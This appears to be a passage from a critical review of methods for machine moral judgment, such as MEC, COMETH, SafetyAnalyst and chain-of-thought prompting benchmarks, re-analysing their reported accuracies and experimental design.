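MEC comes from a philosophical proposal about *moral uncertainty*, uncertainty about what is right even when all the facts are known. Someone may be unsure, for example, whether the best outcome or a duty not to lie should decide a case. The proposal treats this like other kinds of uncertainty. The person gives each theory a *credence*, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, multiplies it by how strongly the theory favours each option, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the one with the highest total. Kyle Bogosian suggested in 2017 that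 machines could decide this way. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) built and tested a version with language models in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*.

In their notation, with the steps combined, the expected choiceworthiness of an option *A* is

CW(A) = Σ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(A) / σᵢ

CWᵢ(A) is the score that theory *i* gives option A, and C(Tᵢ) is the credence in the theory. The standard deviation σᵢ measures the spread of the theory's scores. Dividing by it puts the theories on a similar scale, which is necessary because a point of utility and a probability of being permissible have no common unit. Before this step, the full method merges theories whose scores are already comparable. If a theory only ranks options, each option's score is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it.

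MEC computes the same kind of weighted sum as Kaleido, but it weights theories by credence instead of values by relevance. Kaleido recalculates relevance for each act, while MEC's credences stay the same from one case to the next, so utilitarianism gets the same weight in a question about vaccines as in one about table manners.

Takeshita and colleagues built the three judges by training separate copies of DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model much smaller than Delphi, on the utilitarian, deontological and virtue parts of ETHICS. The utilitarian model scores how pleasant a situation is. The deontological model receives the phrase "I am a human" followed by the act and estimates how likely the act is to be permissible. The virtue model picks the most fitting of 695 character traits, such as honest or cruel, and a separate dictionary gives a score for how positive that word is. The team gave the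 three theories equal credence because a survey of philosophers had found that 32% favour consequentialism, 31% deontology and 37% virtue ethics.

None of the judges represents its theory very faithfully, and the researchers acknowledge this about the training data. Non-specialist crowdworkers wrote the examples. For utilitarianism, they rated the well-being of the person in the sentence, while the theory counts everyone affected. A model trained this way might approve of a profitable theft because the thief ends up happier. The virtue score is close to an ordinary judgment of good or bad, since it depends on whether the best description of the agent is a compliment.

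### With two options, the sum becomes a vote

Bogosian proposed calculating σ over a representative range of actions, so that a theory's scores would reflect how much was at stake in each case. Takeshita and colleagues found such a range hard to choose and used only the options in the case at hand, so their scores don't reflect the stakes in this way.

With two options, σ is half the difference between their scores, so dividing that difference by σ always gives 2. Each theory therefore adds the same lead to the option it scores higher, and with equal credences, the option that scores higher under two of the three theories wins. How strongly a theory favors an option has no effect, although a weighted sum is supposed to take this into account.

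A third option restores the strengths in an odd way. In this invented example, the options are to tell a white lie, tell the truth or insult the friend.

| Theory | Lie | Truth | Insult | Lie's lead over truth without the insult | Lie's lead with the insult listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | +2.00 | +2.01 |
| Deontology | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.0 | −2.00 | −0.80 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.9 | −2.00 | −0.50 |
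| Total | | | | −2.00 | +0.71 |

Telling the truth wins when the only other option is lying. Adding an insult as a third option makes lying win, even though all three theories rank the insult last and their original scores for the other two options haven't changed. The insult scores so badly in deontology and virtue ethics that the gap between lying and telling the truth becomes small by comparison. Scaling the scores against a fixed set of representative actions would prevent this reversal, so the problem is the shortcut of using only the available options, not weighting theories by credence.

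### MEC's scores on ETHICS

The three judges do well on the parts of ETHICS they were trained for. The figures for the other models below come from earlier work. Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent on the ordinary test, followed by the accuracy on the Hard Test.

| Model | Deontology | Virtue | Utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 78.0 / 59.4 | 76.3 / 50.9 | 81.6 / 73.6 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 64.1 / 37.2 | 64.1 / 37.8 | 81.9 / 67.4 |
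| Delphi, 100 examples per part | 49.6 / 31.0 | 29.5 / 18.2 | 84.9 / 76.0 |
| Random guessing | 6.3 / 6.3 | 8.2 / 8.2 | 50.0 / 50.0 |

DeBERTa's lead over Delphi on deontology and virtue is not evidence for MEC, because the table shows single models before any aggregation. Delphi also had only 100 training examples for each part, while DeBERTa had the full set.

MEC's sum was tested on the short commonsense cases, which none of its three judges had trained on. The utilitarian model was right on 76.5% of them, the deontological model on 71.5% and the virtue model on 77.1%. MEC was right on 82.3%, 5.2 points above the best of the three. If the Norm Bank's version of these short cases is about equally hard, MEC falls between Kaleido (77.9%) and Delphi (86.2%).

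That is a good result for judges that weren't trained on commonsense verdicts, although the setup isn't quite zero-shot. The utilitarian model's scores have no natural boundary between right and wrong, so Takeshita and colleagues used 1,000 labelled commonsense examples to set one. All four parts of ETHICS also come from the same project, so the judges had been trained on similar sentences.

The improvement from combining the theories can be explained without moral philosophy, since several judges that make different mistakes usually do better together than alone. If the three models' errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 84.5% of the time. MEC's 82.3% is slightly lower, presumably because the models share some errors. A useful control would replace the theory-trained models with three judges trained on random portions of the same data. If that group also reached 82%, the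 benefit would come from pooling judges rather than from the theories.

The benchmark is also a poor match for the method's purpose. MEC is meant for cases where the theories disagree and nobody knows which is right, but Hendrycks and colleagues chose clear-cut cases on which annotators agreed. The MEC researchers also point out that they built the method partly to avoid copying common sense where it is mistaken, so some disagreement with the labels might be desirable, even though an accuracy score counts it as error.

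### Sixteen pairs and three philosophers

Takeshita and colleagues also compared MEC directly with Delphi on 20 pairs of sentences from the commonsense test. They asked three Japanese doctoral students in philosophy whether each system's output matched their own moral judgment. The students couldn't evaluate four of the pairs because the sentences lacked context. Of the remaining 16, they agreed with Delphi on 13 (81%) and with MEC on 14 (88%).

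MEC got only one more pair right than Delphi. If both systems had a true accuracy of 81%, MEC would still get 14 or more pairs right about 40% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 57% to 93% for Delphi and from 64% to 97% for MEC, so either system could be much better than the other. Reliably detecting a real difference of this size would take about 500 pairs, or fewer if the systems tend to fail on the same ones.

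Takeshita and colleagues had expected Delphi to do better because it had trained on commonsense judgments, but they report little difference between the systems. The experiment, which they acknowledge is small, gives no reason to think that MEC beats Delphi and is only weak evidence that the two are about equally good. MEC also ranks the two acts in a pair, while Delphi judges each act separately. Ranking should be easier when one act is plainly worse.

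The students also checked whether each judge's answers fitted its theory. They approved all 12 answers they could evaluate for utilitarianism, 13 of 15 for deontology and all 17 for virtue ethics. With so few cases, these numbers mainly rule out very poor agreement between the answers and the theories.

Takeshita and colleagues had hoped that showing each theory's verdict would serve as an explanation and make MEC a better adviser than Delphi. One of the three students thought MEC would be more helpful to a non-expert, because consulting several positions seemed more plausible. The other two thought neither system would help a non-expert, and all three thought neither would help an expert. They objected that neither system gives reasons. Learning that the truth scores two points higher than the lie under virtue ethics doesn't tell a person what is wrong with the lie, whereas Kaleido's list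 would at least include honesty.

### Discarding a judgment or adding it in

Delphi Hybrid's constraint solver can discard a judgment that conflicts with the others, while MEC's weighted sum keeps every score. If the nodes in the genocide graph were scored −1 for negative, 0 for neutral and +1 for positive, they would total −12, compared with −17 if every node were negative. The verdict is the same, but the total still reflects the two dissenting nodes. After the solver removes them, the vote is nine to zero, and a user who saw only this count might think that none of Delphi's judgments had conflicted.

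Discarding a dissenting judgment helps when that judgment is a mistake. One absurdly high score can decide a sum, especially when the other scores are close to balanced. The solver limits this risk because it usually discards a judgment that conflicts with many others, however extreme it is. But this helps only if the group is more reliable than the exception. Suppose nine judgments favor an operation and the tenth opposes it because the patient refused. The solver may discard the only judgment that matters, whereas that judgment can still decide a sum if its score is large enough.

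Which treatment makes sense depends on why the judgments disagree. If Delphi gives different verdicts on two wordings of the same act, at least one is wrong, so discarding the odd one out is reasonable. But "Achieving a greater good is positive" and "mass genocide is negative" can both be true, because the greater good can be a real consideration that the killing vastly outweighs. Ross would have said the same of two conflicting duties. A system that deletes either judgment as inconsistent wrongly treats a moral conflict as a logical contradiction.

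*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) takes this distinction into account when using a logic solver. It prompts a language model, Gemma-4 31B, to find moral dilemmas in a text and write the two competing duties as formal statements. The duties should exclude each other where possible, because that makes the case a genuine dilemma. Delphi Hybrid, by contrast, tries to remove such incompatibilities.

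A pipeline could also combine the two aggregation rules. It could prompt a model about each consideration in several wordings, use a solver to drop answers that contradict the rest, and then add up the considerations that remain. If honesty conflicted with kindness, the score for honesty would be more reliable, and kindness would still count against it. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Takeshita and colleagues tested this combination.

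## COMETH: extracting features of the situation and learning their weights

MEC gives each of its theories the same weight, and Delphi Hybrid uses only two weights, 3 and 1. In *Morality is Contextual* (December 2025, revised October 2026), Morlat, Nahon and colleagues describe COMETH, a system that instead uses judged cases to learn how much each feature of a situation counts. They report that COMETH matches the majority human judgment about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for the same language models prompted directly.

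None of the pipelines above beat a direct predictor by nearly that much on moral verdicts. But COMETH learned from human judgments of these same scenarios, while the prompted models were given none, so the doubling could come from the labels rather than the decomposition.

### Grouping scenarios by how people judged them

The scenarios are based on ambiguous dilemmas in MoralChoice, the dataset on which Sorensen and colleagues tested entropy. Morlat and colleagues kept the dilemmas in which an action breaks exactly one of Gert's rules and used GPT-4 to reduce them to six general actions: practicing euthanasia, killing to protect, lying out of self-interest, lying to support someone, stealing and joining an illegal protest. They then wrote 50 scenarios for each action, partly with GPT-4 and partly by hand, in which a third person has already acted. The 101 participants, mostly Spanish and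 French, each judged 50 scenarios by answering "blame", "neutral" or "support", which gave about 17 judgments per scenario.

COMETH first identifies which of the six actions a scenario describes. A language model shortens the scenario to a phrase for the main act, and a standard clustering method (K-means) sorts the embeddings of these phrases into six groups. The shortening step was unnecessary on this dataset. Clustering the original texts scored 0.98, compared with 0.90 for the best shortened versions, where 1 is a perfect match with the true actions and 0 is chance. The researchers attribute this to the scenarios' uniform wording and expect shortening to matter more for varied text.

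Within each action, COMETH then clusters the scenarios by how people judged them, ignoring the text. It compares a scenario's judgments with those of each existing cluster using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution describes another:

D = Σ p(r) × ln(p(r) / q(r))

Here *r* runs over the three answers, p(r) is the share of people who gave that answer for the scenario, and q(r) is the share in the cluster. In an invented example, a cluster has 60% blame, 30% neutral and 10% support. A scenario with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% has a divergence of 0.05 from it, and one with 20%, 30% and 50% has a divergence of 0.58. COMETH adds a scenario to the closest cluster if the divergence is below 0.12 and otherwise starts a new one. It also merges clusters that become very similar. It produced four to six clusters per action.

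The threshold of 0.12 is rather strict for so few judgments, since Morlat and colleagues chose it using artificial samples of 1,000 each. A standard approximation suggests that with only 17 judgments, about one scenario in eight would miss the threshold by chance even if people's underlying opinions matched the cluster exactly. Merging can repair some of these splits, but some clusters may still reflect who happened to answer.

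### Yes/no features and a weight for each

To connect the judgments to the text, a language model next receives the clusters for one action and names five short features for each cluster, such as "personal gain" or "medicine for child". It must choose features that several scenarios in the cluster share and other clusters lack, and it may not use moral words such as "good" or "justified". The same model then checks every scenario for every feature and answers yes or no.

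COMETH calculates how often each feature occurs in each cluster and learns a weight for each feature. The score of a cluster for a new scenario is a weighted log-likelihood, which can be written as

S(c) = Σ w(f) × ln P(x(f) | c)

P(x(f) | c) is the probability of the scenario's answer on feature *f* in cluster *c*, and w(f) is the feature's weight. The clusters' scores then become probabilities that add up to 1. The following example uses invented numbers and two clusters of equal size. Most people support the thefts in one cluster ("need") and blame those in the other ("greed"). In the new scenario, a father steals food from a neighbour for his starving children.

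| Feature | Answer | Weight | Share with feature, need / greed | Adds to need | Adds to greed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent need | yes | 1.5 | 0.8 / 0.2 | −0.33 | −2.41 |
| Personal gain | no | 1.0 | 0.1 / 0.6 | −0.11 | −0.92 |
| From neighbours | yes | 0.2 | 0.3 / 0.4 | −0.24 | −0.18 |
| Total | | | | −0.68 | −3.51 |

The total for need is 2.83 higher, which gives a probability of 94%. The system therefore assigns the father's theft to that cluster and outputs its majority label, "support".

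Unlike Kaleido's considerations, COMETH's features have no valence of their own. "Urgent need" makes one cluster more likely, and the verdict comes from people's judgments of that cluster. COMETH also fits its weights separately for each action, so consent can be decisive in euthanasia but irrelevant to theft.

Clustering by judgments causes a problem when people approve of two cases for opposite reasons. In the example of the doctor and the diagnosis, people would presumably approve of telling a patient who wants to know and of staying silent with one who doesn't. If they approve of both equally, the two cases land in the same cluster, where half the patients want to know and half the doctors tell. The cluster of wrong acts has the same proportions, so neither feature helps to tell the clusters apart, whatever its weight. COMETH could handle this only if the language model named the combination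 as a feature, for example "doctor follows the patient's wish".

The yes/no answers can be odd. In one example from Morlat and colleagues, a father steals food to feed his starving children. The model answered yes to "food for family" and "urgent need", but also to "from neighbors", "from warehouses", "fruit from stall", "snacks from cafeteria" and "winter essentials". Nothing in the one-sentence description supports the last five. The researchers consider the answers consistent with what a human would say, which seems generous. Inaccurate answers can still help prediction if the model makes the same mistakes about similar thefts, but they make the weights harder to interpret as reasons.

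### Thirty per cent or forty-four

Morlat and colleagues tested the open models Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-Next 80B. For direct prediction, they used five differently worded prompts to ask each model for one of the three labels. For COMETH, they used three prompts to extract features. The reported 30% for direct prompting is slightly below the 33% expected from guessing uniformly among the three labels.

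The paper's appendix, however, gives direct-prompting scores that average 44%. The difference seems to come from answers that contained none of the three labels, which the scores apparently include as matches. With one prompt, for example, Llama has 100% agreement on euthanasia and a 100% error rate. Subtracting the error rates from the scores lowers the average to 29.6%, which fits the headline figure. The table below gives both versions in per cent, averaged over prompts and actions.

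| Model | Direct, as listed | Unreadable answers | Direct, unreadable counted as wrong | COMETH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 36 | 8 | 28 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51 | 35 | 16 | 57 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 45 | 0 | 45 | 59 |
| Average | 44 | 14 | 30 | 59 |

Counting unreadable answers as matches is a mistake, and it also changes the ranking of Llama's prompts. The paper cites Llama's range of 41% to 64% as evidence that direct prompting is sensitive to wording. But the 64% comes from a prompt that also asked for a confidence score, and 55% of the answers to it were unreadable. If those answers are counted as wrong, this prompt scores about 9%, the lowest of the five.

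Counting unreadable answers as wrong is defensible for a finished product, but the score then reflects both moral judgment and the ability to follow a format. Llama failed mainly on euthanasia, where between 76% and 100% of its answers were unreadable, perhaps because it refused or added commentary. A stricter output format might have fixed some of this without any decomposition.

Qwen gives the cleanest comparison because all its answers were readable. It scored 44% to 46% across the five prompts and 59% with COMETH. The gain for Qwen, the most capable of the three models, is about 15 points, which is well short of a doubling but too large to be chance on 300 scenarios.

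### Large gains on three actions, none on lying

The results behind the average vary widely across the six actions. The next table shows agreement with the majority in per cent. Unreadable answers count as wrong for all three models.

| Action | Qwen, direct | Qwen, COMETH | Three models, direct | Three models, COMETH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 15 | 67 | 19 | 69 |
| Killing to protect | 54 | 91 | 27 | 89 |
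| Stealing | 34 | 79 | 32 | 83 |
| Illegal protest | 62 | 54 | 38 | 47 |
| Lying to support | 59 | 35 | 34 | 34 |
| Lying out of self-interest | 44 | 31 | 29 | 31 |

With Qwen, COMETH does much better on euthanasia, killing to protect and stealing, and worse on the other three. With only 50 scenarios, the 8-point loss on protest could be due to chance, but the 24-point loss on supportive lies is less likely to be. Averaged over the three models, COMETH does about as well as guessing on both kinds of lie. It scores much higher on stealing than on euthanasia in the reported figures, although Morlat and colleagues write that it does better on unambiguous actions such as euthanasia than on contested ones such as stealing.

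If COMETH always picked the right cluster, its majority label would match people's judgment of 92% of the self-interested lies and 78% of the supportive ones. Its failures on lying therefore come from the extracted features, which evidently don't reveal which cluster a lie belongs to, and not from the clusters themselves. Perhaps what people care about in a lie, such as whether the other person would want the truth, is hard to fit into a two-word description of the setting.

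Qwen scored 15% on euthanasia, half what random guessing would score, so it must regularly give a different label from the participants, for instance "neutral" where most of them said "support". A regular mismatch like this is easy to correct with a few labelled cases. Label calibration corrected a similar problem for Kaleido on Social Chemistry, and it might do the same for Qwen's direct answers.

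Another useful baseline would be a system that always gives the most common label for each action. The paper's clustering results put a lower limit on its score. K-means divided the protest scenarios into two clusters whose labels fit 96% of them. Two clusters can have at most two different labels, so the more common one must fit at least 48% of the scenarios. By the same reasoning, the baseline would score at least 47% on euthanasia and 42% on stealing. COMETH averages 47% on protest, so it does no better there than a system that ignores the scenario. It clearly beats the lower limits on the other two actions, although the baseline's actual scores on them could be higher.

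### Had COMETH already seen its test scenarios?

Morlat and colleagues tested the weights by 25-fold cross-validation. They fitted the weights to 48 of an action's 50 scenarios, predicted the labels of the other two, and repeated this until they had tested all 50.

The earlier steps don't seem to have been separated in this way. The paper describes clustering the whole dataset, then giving the clusters to the language model to name features. If so, a test scenario's own human judgments helped define its cluster, and its text helped shape the features. Some features for stealing, such as "fruit from stall" and "smartphone after hours", look like descriptions of individual scenarios, and a theft from outside the dataset would have no such feature written for it.

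A smaller experiment in the appendix adds to this worry. On a separate set of 50 thefts, with features extracted by GPT-4, COMETH's model predicted the right cluster 82% of the time, compared with 46% for logistic regression on the same features. In the log-likelihood formula above, each answer adds a fixed amount to each cluster's score, so logistic regression can represent any rule that COMETH can. The 36-point difference must therefore come from how the two models were fitted. COMETH may overfit less, since it learns one weight per feature where logistic regression learns one per feature and cluster. But COMETH also uses the frequency of each feature in each cluster, and if the researchers computed those frequencies from all 50 scenarios, the test cases contributed to their own predictions. Repeating the clustering, feature extraction and frequency counts inside each fold would show whether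 this leakage explains the difference.

There is some evidence that leakage through the features doesn't explain the whole result. Morlat and colleagues also ran COMETH with features they assigned by hand while writing the scenarios, before anyone had judged them. The judgments can't have influenced these features, yet average agreement was again 59%. The clusters still came from the full dataset, so the check is only partial.

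With the hand-made features, agreement rose from 47% to 94% on protest and from 69% to 90% on euthanasia, but fell from 89% to 44% on killing to protect and to 20% on self-interested lies. The researchers conclude that better features can produce high agreement, and the protest result supports this. Agreement on killing to protect may have fallen because the language model had found something the researchers overlooked, or because it had benefited from seeing the scenarios already sorted by human judgment.

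### The comparison that would isolate the structure

For each action, COMETH learns from roughly 800 individual judgments (48 scenarios with about 17 judgments each), while the prompted models receive only an instruction and the scenario. The comparison therefore unfairly favors COMETH, whereas the one between Kaleido and Delphi favored the direct predictor, which had the human labels.

In an ablation reported in the appendix, the researchers kept COMETH's clusters and features but skipped the step that fits the feature weights to human judgments. Average agreement fell to 27%, below both uniform guessing and the 45% that Qwen reached when prompted directly, even though the reduced version still used human judgments to form its clusters. COMETH's lead over direct prompting therefore depends on fitting the weights. The features may still be useful, because with equal weights many irrelevant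 features can outweigh a few informative ones.

A fairer test would give the direct predictor the same labelled scenarios, most simply by putting the 48 judged scenarios in the prompt and asking the model about the remaining two. Three examples in the prompt raised GPT-3's three-label accuracy on the Norm Bank by about 8 points. A similar improvement would close more than half of Qwen's 15-point gap, though GPT-3 was a much older model and the Norm Bank is a different task.

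Another missing baseline is a classifier trained on text embeddings. COMETH already uses an embedding model to recognize the action, so the researchers could have trained a logistic regression on the embeddings of the same 48 scenarios. If the regression scored about 59%, naming features would make the system easier to interpret but no more accurate.

The embedding classifier might well do worse, though. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) tested how well a linear model could use language models' internal activations to predict ten scores for how people categorized each case morally, covering virtues and vices such as care and harm. The best result, from Llama 3.1 8B, explained 26% of the variation on unseen cases. This figure is only a rough guide, because those scores describe which moral categories apply, whereas COMETH predicts a verdict.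 Still, it suggests that 48 examples may be too few for a classifier working from raw embeddings, and that a short list of named features could help by leaving less to learn. The abstract features in Kim and colleagues' model of the Moral Machine appeared to help in that way.

COMETH also uses more computation than the direct predictor, because it checks about 25 features for each scenario instead of making a single prediction. The researchers could have taken a vote over 25 direct predictions to match this, but the low score of the version without fitted weights suggests that extra computation alone explains little of the gain.

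### Fixing the features before seeing the test cases

*SafetyAnalyst*, which learns 28 parameters for judging requests to an AI model, avoids part of COMETH's problem. It takes most of its categories of harm from an existing list of AI risks based on government and company policies, so the test cases did not influence them. For each request, a language model lists the people a helpful answer might affect, the harmful and beneficial actions that could follow, and the effects of each action. It also rates each effect for likelihood, severity and immediacy. For each effect, the system multiplies the weights for these ratings and for the type of action, then adds up the products.

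The fitted weights are easy to read. Defamation received the highest weight of any type of harmful action, followed by harm to children. A beneficial effect counted 7.59% as much as a harmful one, so it would take about 13 comparable benefits to cancel one harm. A user who finds this too cautious can raise the weight on benefits directly.

The developers also tested their weights more strictly than Morlat and colleagues tested COMETH's. They fitted the weights to 500 labelled prompts from one dataset, froze them, and applied them to public benchmarks from other sources. The system's F1 score, which penalizes both missed harms and false alarms, was 0.89 on 300 unseen prompts from the original dataset and averaged 0.81 on the public benchmarks. Existing moderation systems averaged below 0.72.

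Those systems had different base models and training data, so it is unclear, as with COMETH, how much of the 0.09-point lead comes from the method. Before learning any weights, the developers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 18.5 million harms, benefits and ratings written by larger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A fairer comparison would train the same Llama model to predict the verdict directly, using safe-or-unsafe labels from those larger models for the same 19,000 prompts, and then adjust it on the same 500 labelled prompts. Any remaining lead would be much stronger evidence for listing harms and benefits, at least for deciding which requests are safe to answer.

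## Prompts that make a model work through values first: two benchmarks that disagree

COMETH and SafetyAnalyst need labelled cases to fit their weights. Prompting a general language model to write about the considerations before it answers avoids this requirement. Unlike a decomposed pipeline, this method doesn't score the considerations or apply an aggregation rule, and the model forms the verdict itself after writing its analysis. A reader can see which values the model mentioned, but can't tell how much each one counted or set one to zero, as a user of Kaleido can.

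### MoralCoT: asking what a rule is for

Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When to Make Exceptions*, introduced an early prompt of this kind, called MoralCoT. "CoT" stands for *chain of thought*, which means having a model write out intermediate steps. They designed MoralCoT to predict when people think it is all right to break a rule, so it has the model state the rule's purpose and who would be better or worse off before giving a verdict. For example, most people would presumably let someone skip a queue to ask for a spoon, because the queue is there to share out the waiting fairly and handing over a spoon delays nobody by much.

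The test set, MoralExceptQA, has 148 short stories about cutting in line, damaging property and cannonballing into a pool. Jin and colleagues report that MoralCoT beat seven existing language models by 6.2% in F1. This is limited evidence, because six points of accuracy on 148 stories would be about nine stories, and the 95% confidence interval for a single score is roughly 8 points either way. The stories also cover only three kinds of rule. The researchers suggest that modelling human reasoning might be necessary to capture how flexible people are about rules, but a gain from one prompt can't rule out that another method would have done as well.

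### Twelve open models and four prompts

Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, ran a much larger test, with 12 open models of 3 to 123 billion parameters. They used no training and no worked examples, and compared four prompts:

- *Label only* asks for one of two labels.
- *Reason then label* asks for reasoning of any kind, then the label.
- *Schwartz + care ethics* tells the model to take the part of someone who holds the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as benevolence, security and conformity. The model analyses the case and picks a label, then reconsiders it from the standpoint of care ethics, which stresses empathy and relationships, and gives a final label.
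- *First principles* asks the model to break the case into fundamental truths, examine how these bear on the value at stake, and draw a conclusion.

The researchers chose the last two by testing alternatives. They paired four lists of values with eight ethical theories, tried all 32 pairings on two of the models and kept the best. They also tried six reasoning strategies, including weighing harms against benefits and analyzing each stakeholder's perspective, and reasoning from first principles did best. The choice among the value prompts seems to matter little. Schwartz's values with care ethics averaged 62.7% and moral foundations theory with deontology averaged 62.3%, while scores for a single pairing varied by 6 points or more between datasets and models.

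The next table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the 12 models. Guessing would score about 50% on each dataset.

| Dataset | Test items | Label only | Reason then label | Schwartz + care ethics | First principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Kaleidoscope | 18,387 | 68.5 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 73.8 |
| UniMoral | 582 | 63.8 | 65.7 | 67.0 | 69.3 |
| MoralExceptQA | 148 | 58.3 | 61.6 | 63.1 | 67.2 |
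| ETHICS, deontology (Hard Test) | 3,536 | 59.1 | 63.5 | 61.4 | 67.7 |

Chakraborty and colleagues estimated the average effects with a regression that controlled for model and dataset. Compared with the label-only prompt, reasoning added 3.6 points, Schwartz + care ethics added 3.7 and first principles added 7.3. Picking the best prompts on two models doesn't seem to have inflated these figures, because the other ten models gained just as much.

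The regression explains 92% of the variation in accuracy, but most of that variation is between models and between datasets. The prompt accounts for only about a sixth of what the three factors explain together. The researchers nevertheless take the 92% as confirmation that the structure of the prompt is central.

Their paper also contains two opposite claims about size, that small and medium models benefit disproportionately and that larger models benefit more. The averages over the four datasets support neither:

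| Models | Label only | Reason then label | Schwartz + care ethics | First principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (3–8 billion parameters) | 60.1 | 62.9 | 63.9 | 67.5 |
| Medium (12–15 billion) | 62.0 | 65.9 | 65.5 | 69.0 |
| Large (32–123 billion) | 66.9 | 70.5 | 70.7 | 73.5 |

First-principles prompting added 7.4 points for the small models, 7.0 for the medium ones and 6.6 for the large ones. With it, the small models slightly outscored the large ones that gave only a label.

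### Do the values help, or would any reasoning do?

The value prompt is best compared with plain reasoning, since both have the model write before it answers. Schwartz + care ethics, which names ten values and an ethical theory, scored only 0.3 points higher on average than reason-then-label, which just asks for reasons. On the deontology items, the value prompt scored 2.1 points lower, and eight of the 12 models did worse with it.

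The first-principles prompt improved on plain reasoning by 3.7 points. Its first step concerns facts rather than values, so it may help mainly by making the model work out what happened. Lourie and colleagues suspected that much of the difficulty of Scruples lies in establishing those facts.

The first-principles prompt printed in the paper most likely contains a copying mistake. It has a slot for "the provided Label" and an instruction to make the reasoning fit that label. If the researchers had filled the slot with the right answer, the test would be worthless, but they probably didn't. The models scored only 74% on Value Kaleidoscope with this prompt, when copying the label would have given nearly 100%, and a sample output for a trolley case ends with the wrong label. The printed text also closely matches a prompt from a later experiment in which the model was meant to see the label. The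 apparent mistake still matters because it affects the prompt with the largest gain.

The label-only baseline also may not have measured direct prediction. Its prompt asks for one label "in the last line", which encourages the model to write something first, and the published sample answers to this prompt contain several sentences of moral reasoning. If such answers were common, the study may understate what reasoning adds.

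The paper's worked examples don't help settle any of this. One is meant to show the two structured prompts leading models to wrong answers, but every answer shown for those prompts matches the annotator's choice.

### What counts as the right answer

The four datasets define a correct answer in different ways. The largest, Value Kaleidoscope, doesn't test verdicts on acts. It is ValuePrism, the dataset that GPT-4 generated for Kaleido. Each test item gives a situation and one value, and the model has to decide whether the value supports or opposes the act. For diverting a trolley so that it kills one person instead of a group, the right answer is "support" if the value is preservation of life and "oppose" if it is autonomy.

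The gains on this dataset are therefore gains in predicting valence, which is one step in a pipeline, and they are measured by agreement with GPT-4. The reason-then-label prompt also sets a slightly different task from the label-only prompt, because it has the model decide whether to support the scenario rather than whether the value supports it.

Scores on Value Kaleidoscope also seem to level off at about 79%. Llama 3.3 70B scored 78.2% with the label-only prompt and between 78.9% and 79.3% with the other three. Kaleido, which was trained on GPT-4's labels, reached only 80.8%, with "either" as a third option, so 79% may be close to the limit for a model without that training.

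UniMoral instead tests whether a model can predict what a particular annotator chose. Each item has a dilemma, two options and the annotator's short self-description. In one item, a doctor has one organ to give to either a child or a renowned scientist. The annotator, a retiree who often thinks about the importance of knowledge, chose the scientist. A model that chose the child would be marked wrong, although many people would agree with that choice.

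The deontology items ask whether a duty or an excuse is reasonable. Chakraborty and colleagues scored these items individually, while Hendrycks and colleagues scored them in groups of four. The best individual score was 76.4%, from the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large prompted with first principles. DeBERTa, one of the small judges in MEC, got all four items right in 59.4% of groups on the same Hard Test after training on ETHICS. If its errors were independent, it would have got about 88% of individual items right. Training on the roughly 18,000 labelled deontology examples evidently helps more on this task than any of the prompts.

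In the paper's last experiment, the researchers had two large models write out their reasoning and trained the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, to imitate it. Accuracy rose substantially on all three datasets they tried. But the large models had seen the correct answer before they wrote, so the small one learned from up to 40,000 labelled cases. The paper has no control trained on the same labels without the reasoning, so the benefit may come from the labels alone, as it could for COMETH.

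### ProMoral-Bench: ten prompts on four stronger models

A year later, Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues (2026), in *ProMoral-Bench*, compared ten prompts on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. They reused two prompts from the 2025 study, calling the Schwartz one *Value-Grounded*, and they counted tokens. Three of their other prompts matter here:

- *Zero-Shot* gives the case and asks for a confidence rating and a label.
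- *Few-Shot-CoT* adds five solved examples, each with a reason of one to three sentences.
- *Thought-Experiment* takes five turns. The model poses counterfactual questions about the case, answers them, writes three summaries of what is at stake, chooses the best summary and bases its label on that.

The ETHICS items are short commonsense cases with two labels. The table gives percentage accuracy and tokens per case, averaged over the four models.

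| Prompt, on ETHICS | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-Shot | 94.6 | 93.7 | 92.6 | 87.7 | 179 |
| Few-Shot-CoT | 95.9 | 91.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 563 |
| Value-Grounded | 89.3 | 88.7 | 88.3 | 87.0 | 1,354 |
| First-Principles | 92.0 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 87.1 | 560 |
| Thought-Experiment | 90.0 | 82.0 | 72.4 | 84.7 | 13,775 |

Working through values lowered accuracy on all four models. The Value-Grounded prompt scored 3.8 points below Zero-Shot on average and used nearly eight times as many tokens. First-Principles scored 1.9 points below Zero-Shot. Thought-Experiment scored 9.9 points below it and used 77 times as many tokens.

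Scruples has long anecdotes and five labels, and the results look quite different:

| Prompt, on Scruples | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-Shot | 50.3 | 54.6 | 34.8 | 49.3 | 657 |
| Few-Shot-CoT | 56.8 | 65.6 | 60.0 | 53.0 | 937 |
| Value-Grounded | 55.7 | 60.7 | 37.1 | 57.1 | 1,968 |
| First-Principles | 47.0 | 63.0 | 49.3 | 59.0 | 1,531 |
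| Thought-Experiment | 27.4 | 33.3 | 15.4 | 39.4 | 16,726 |

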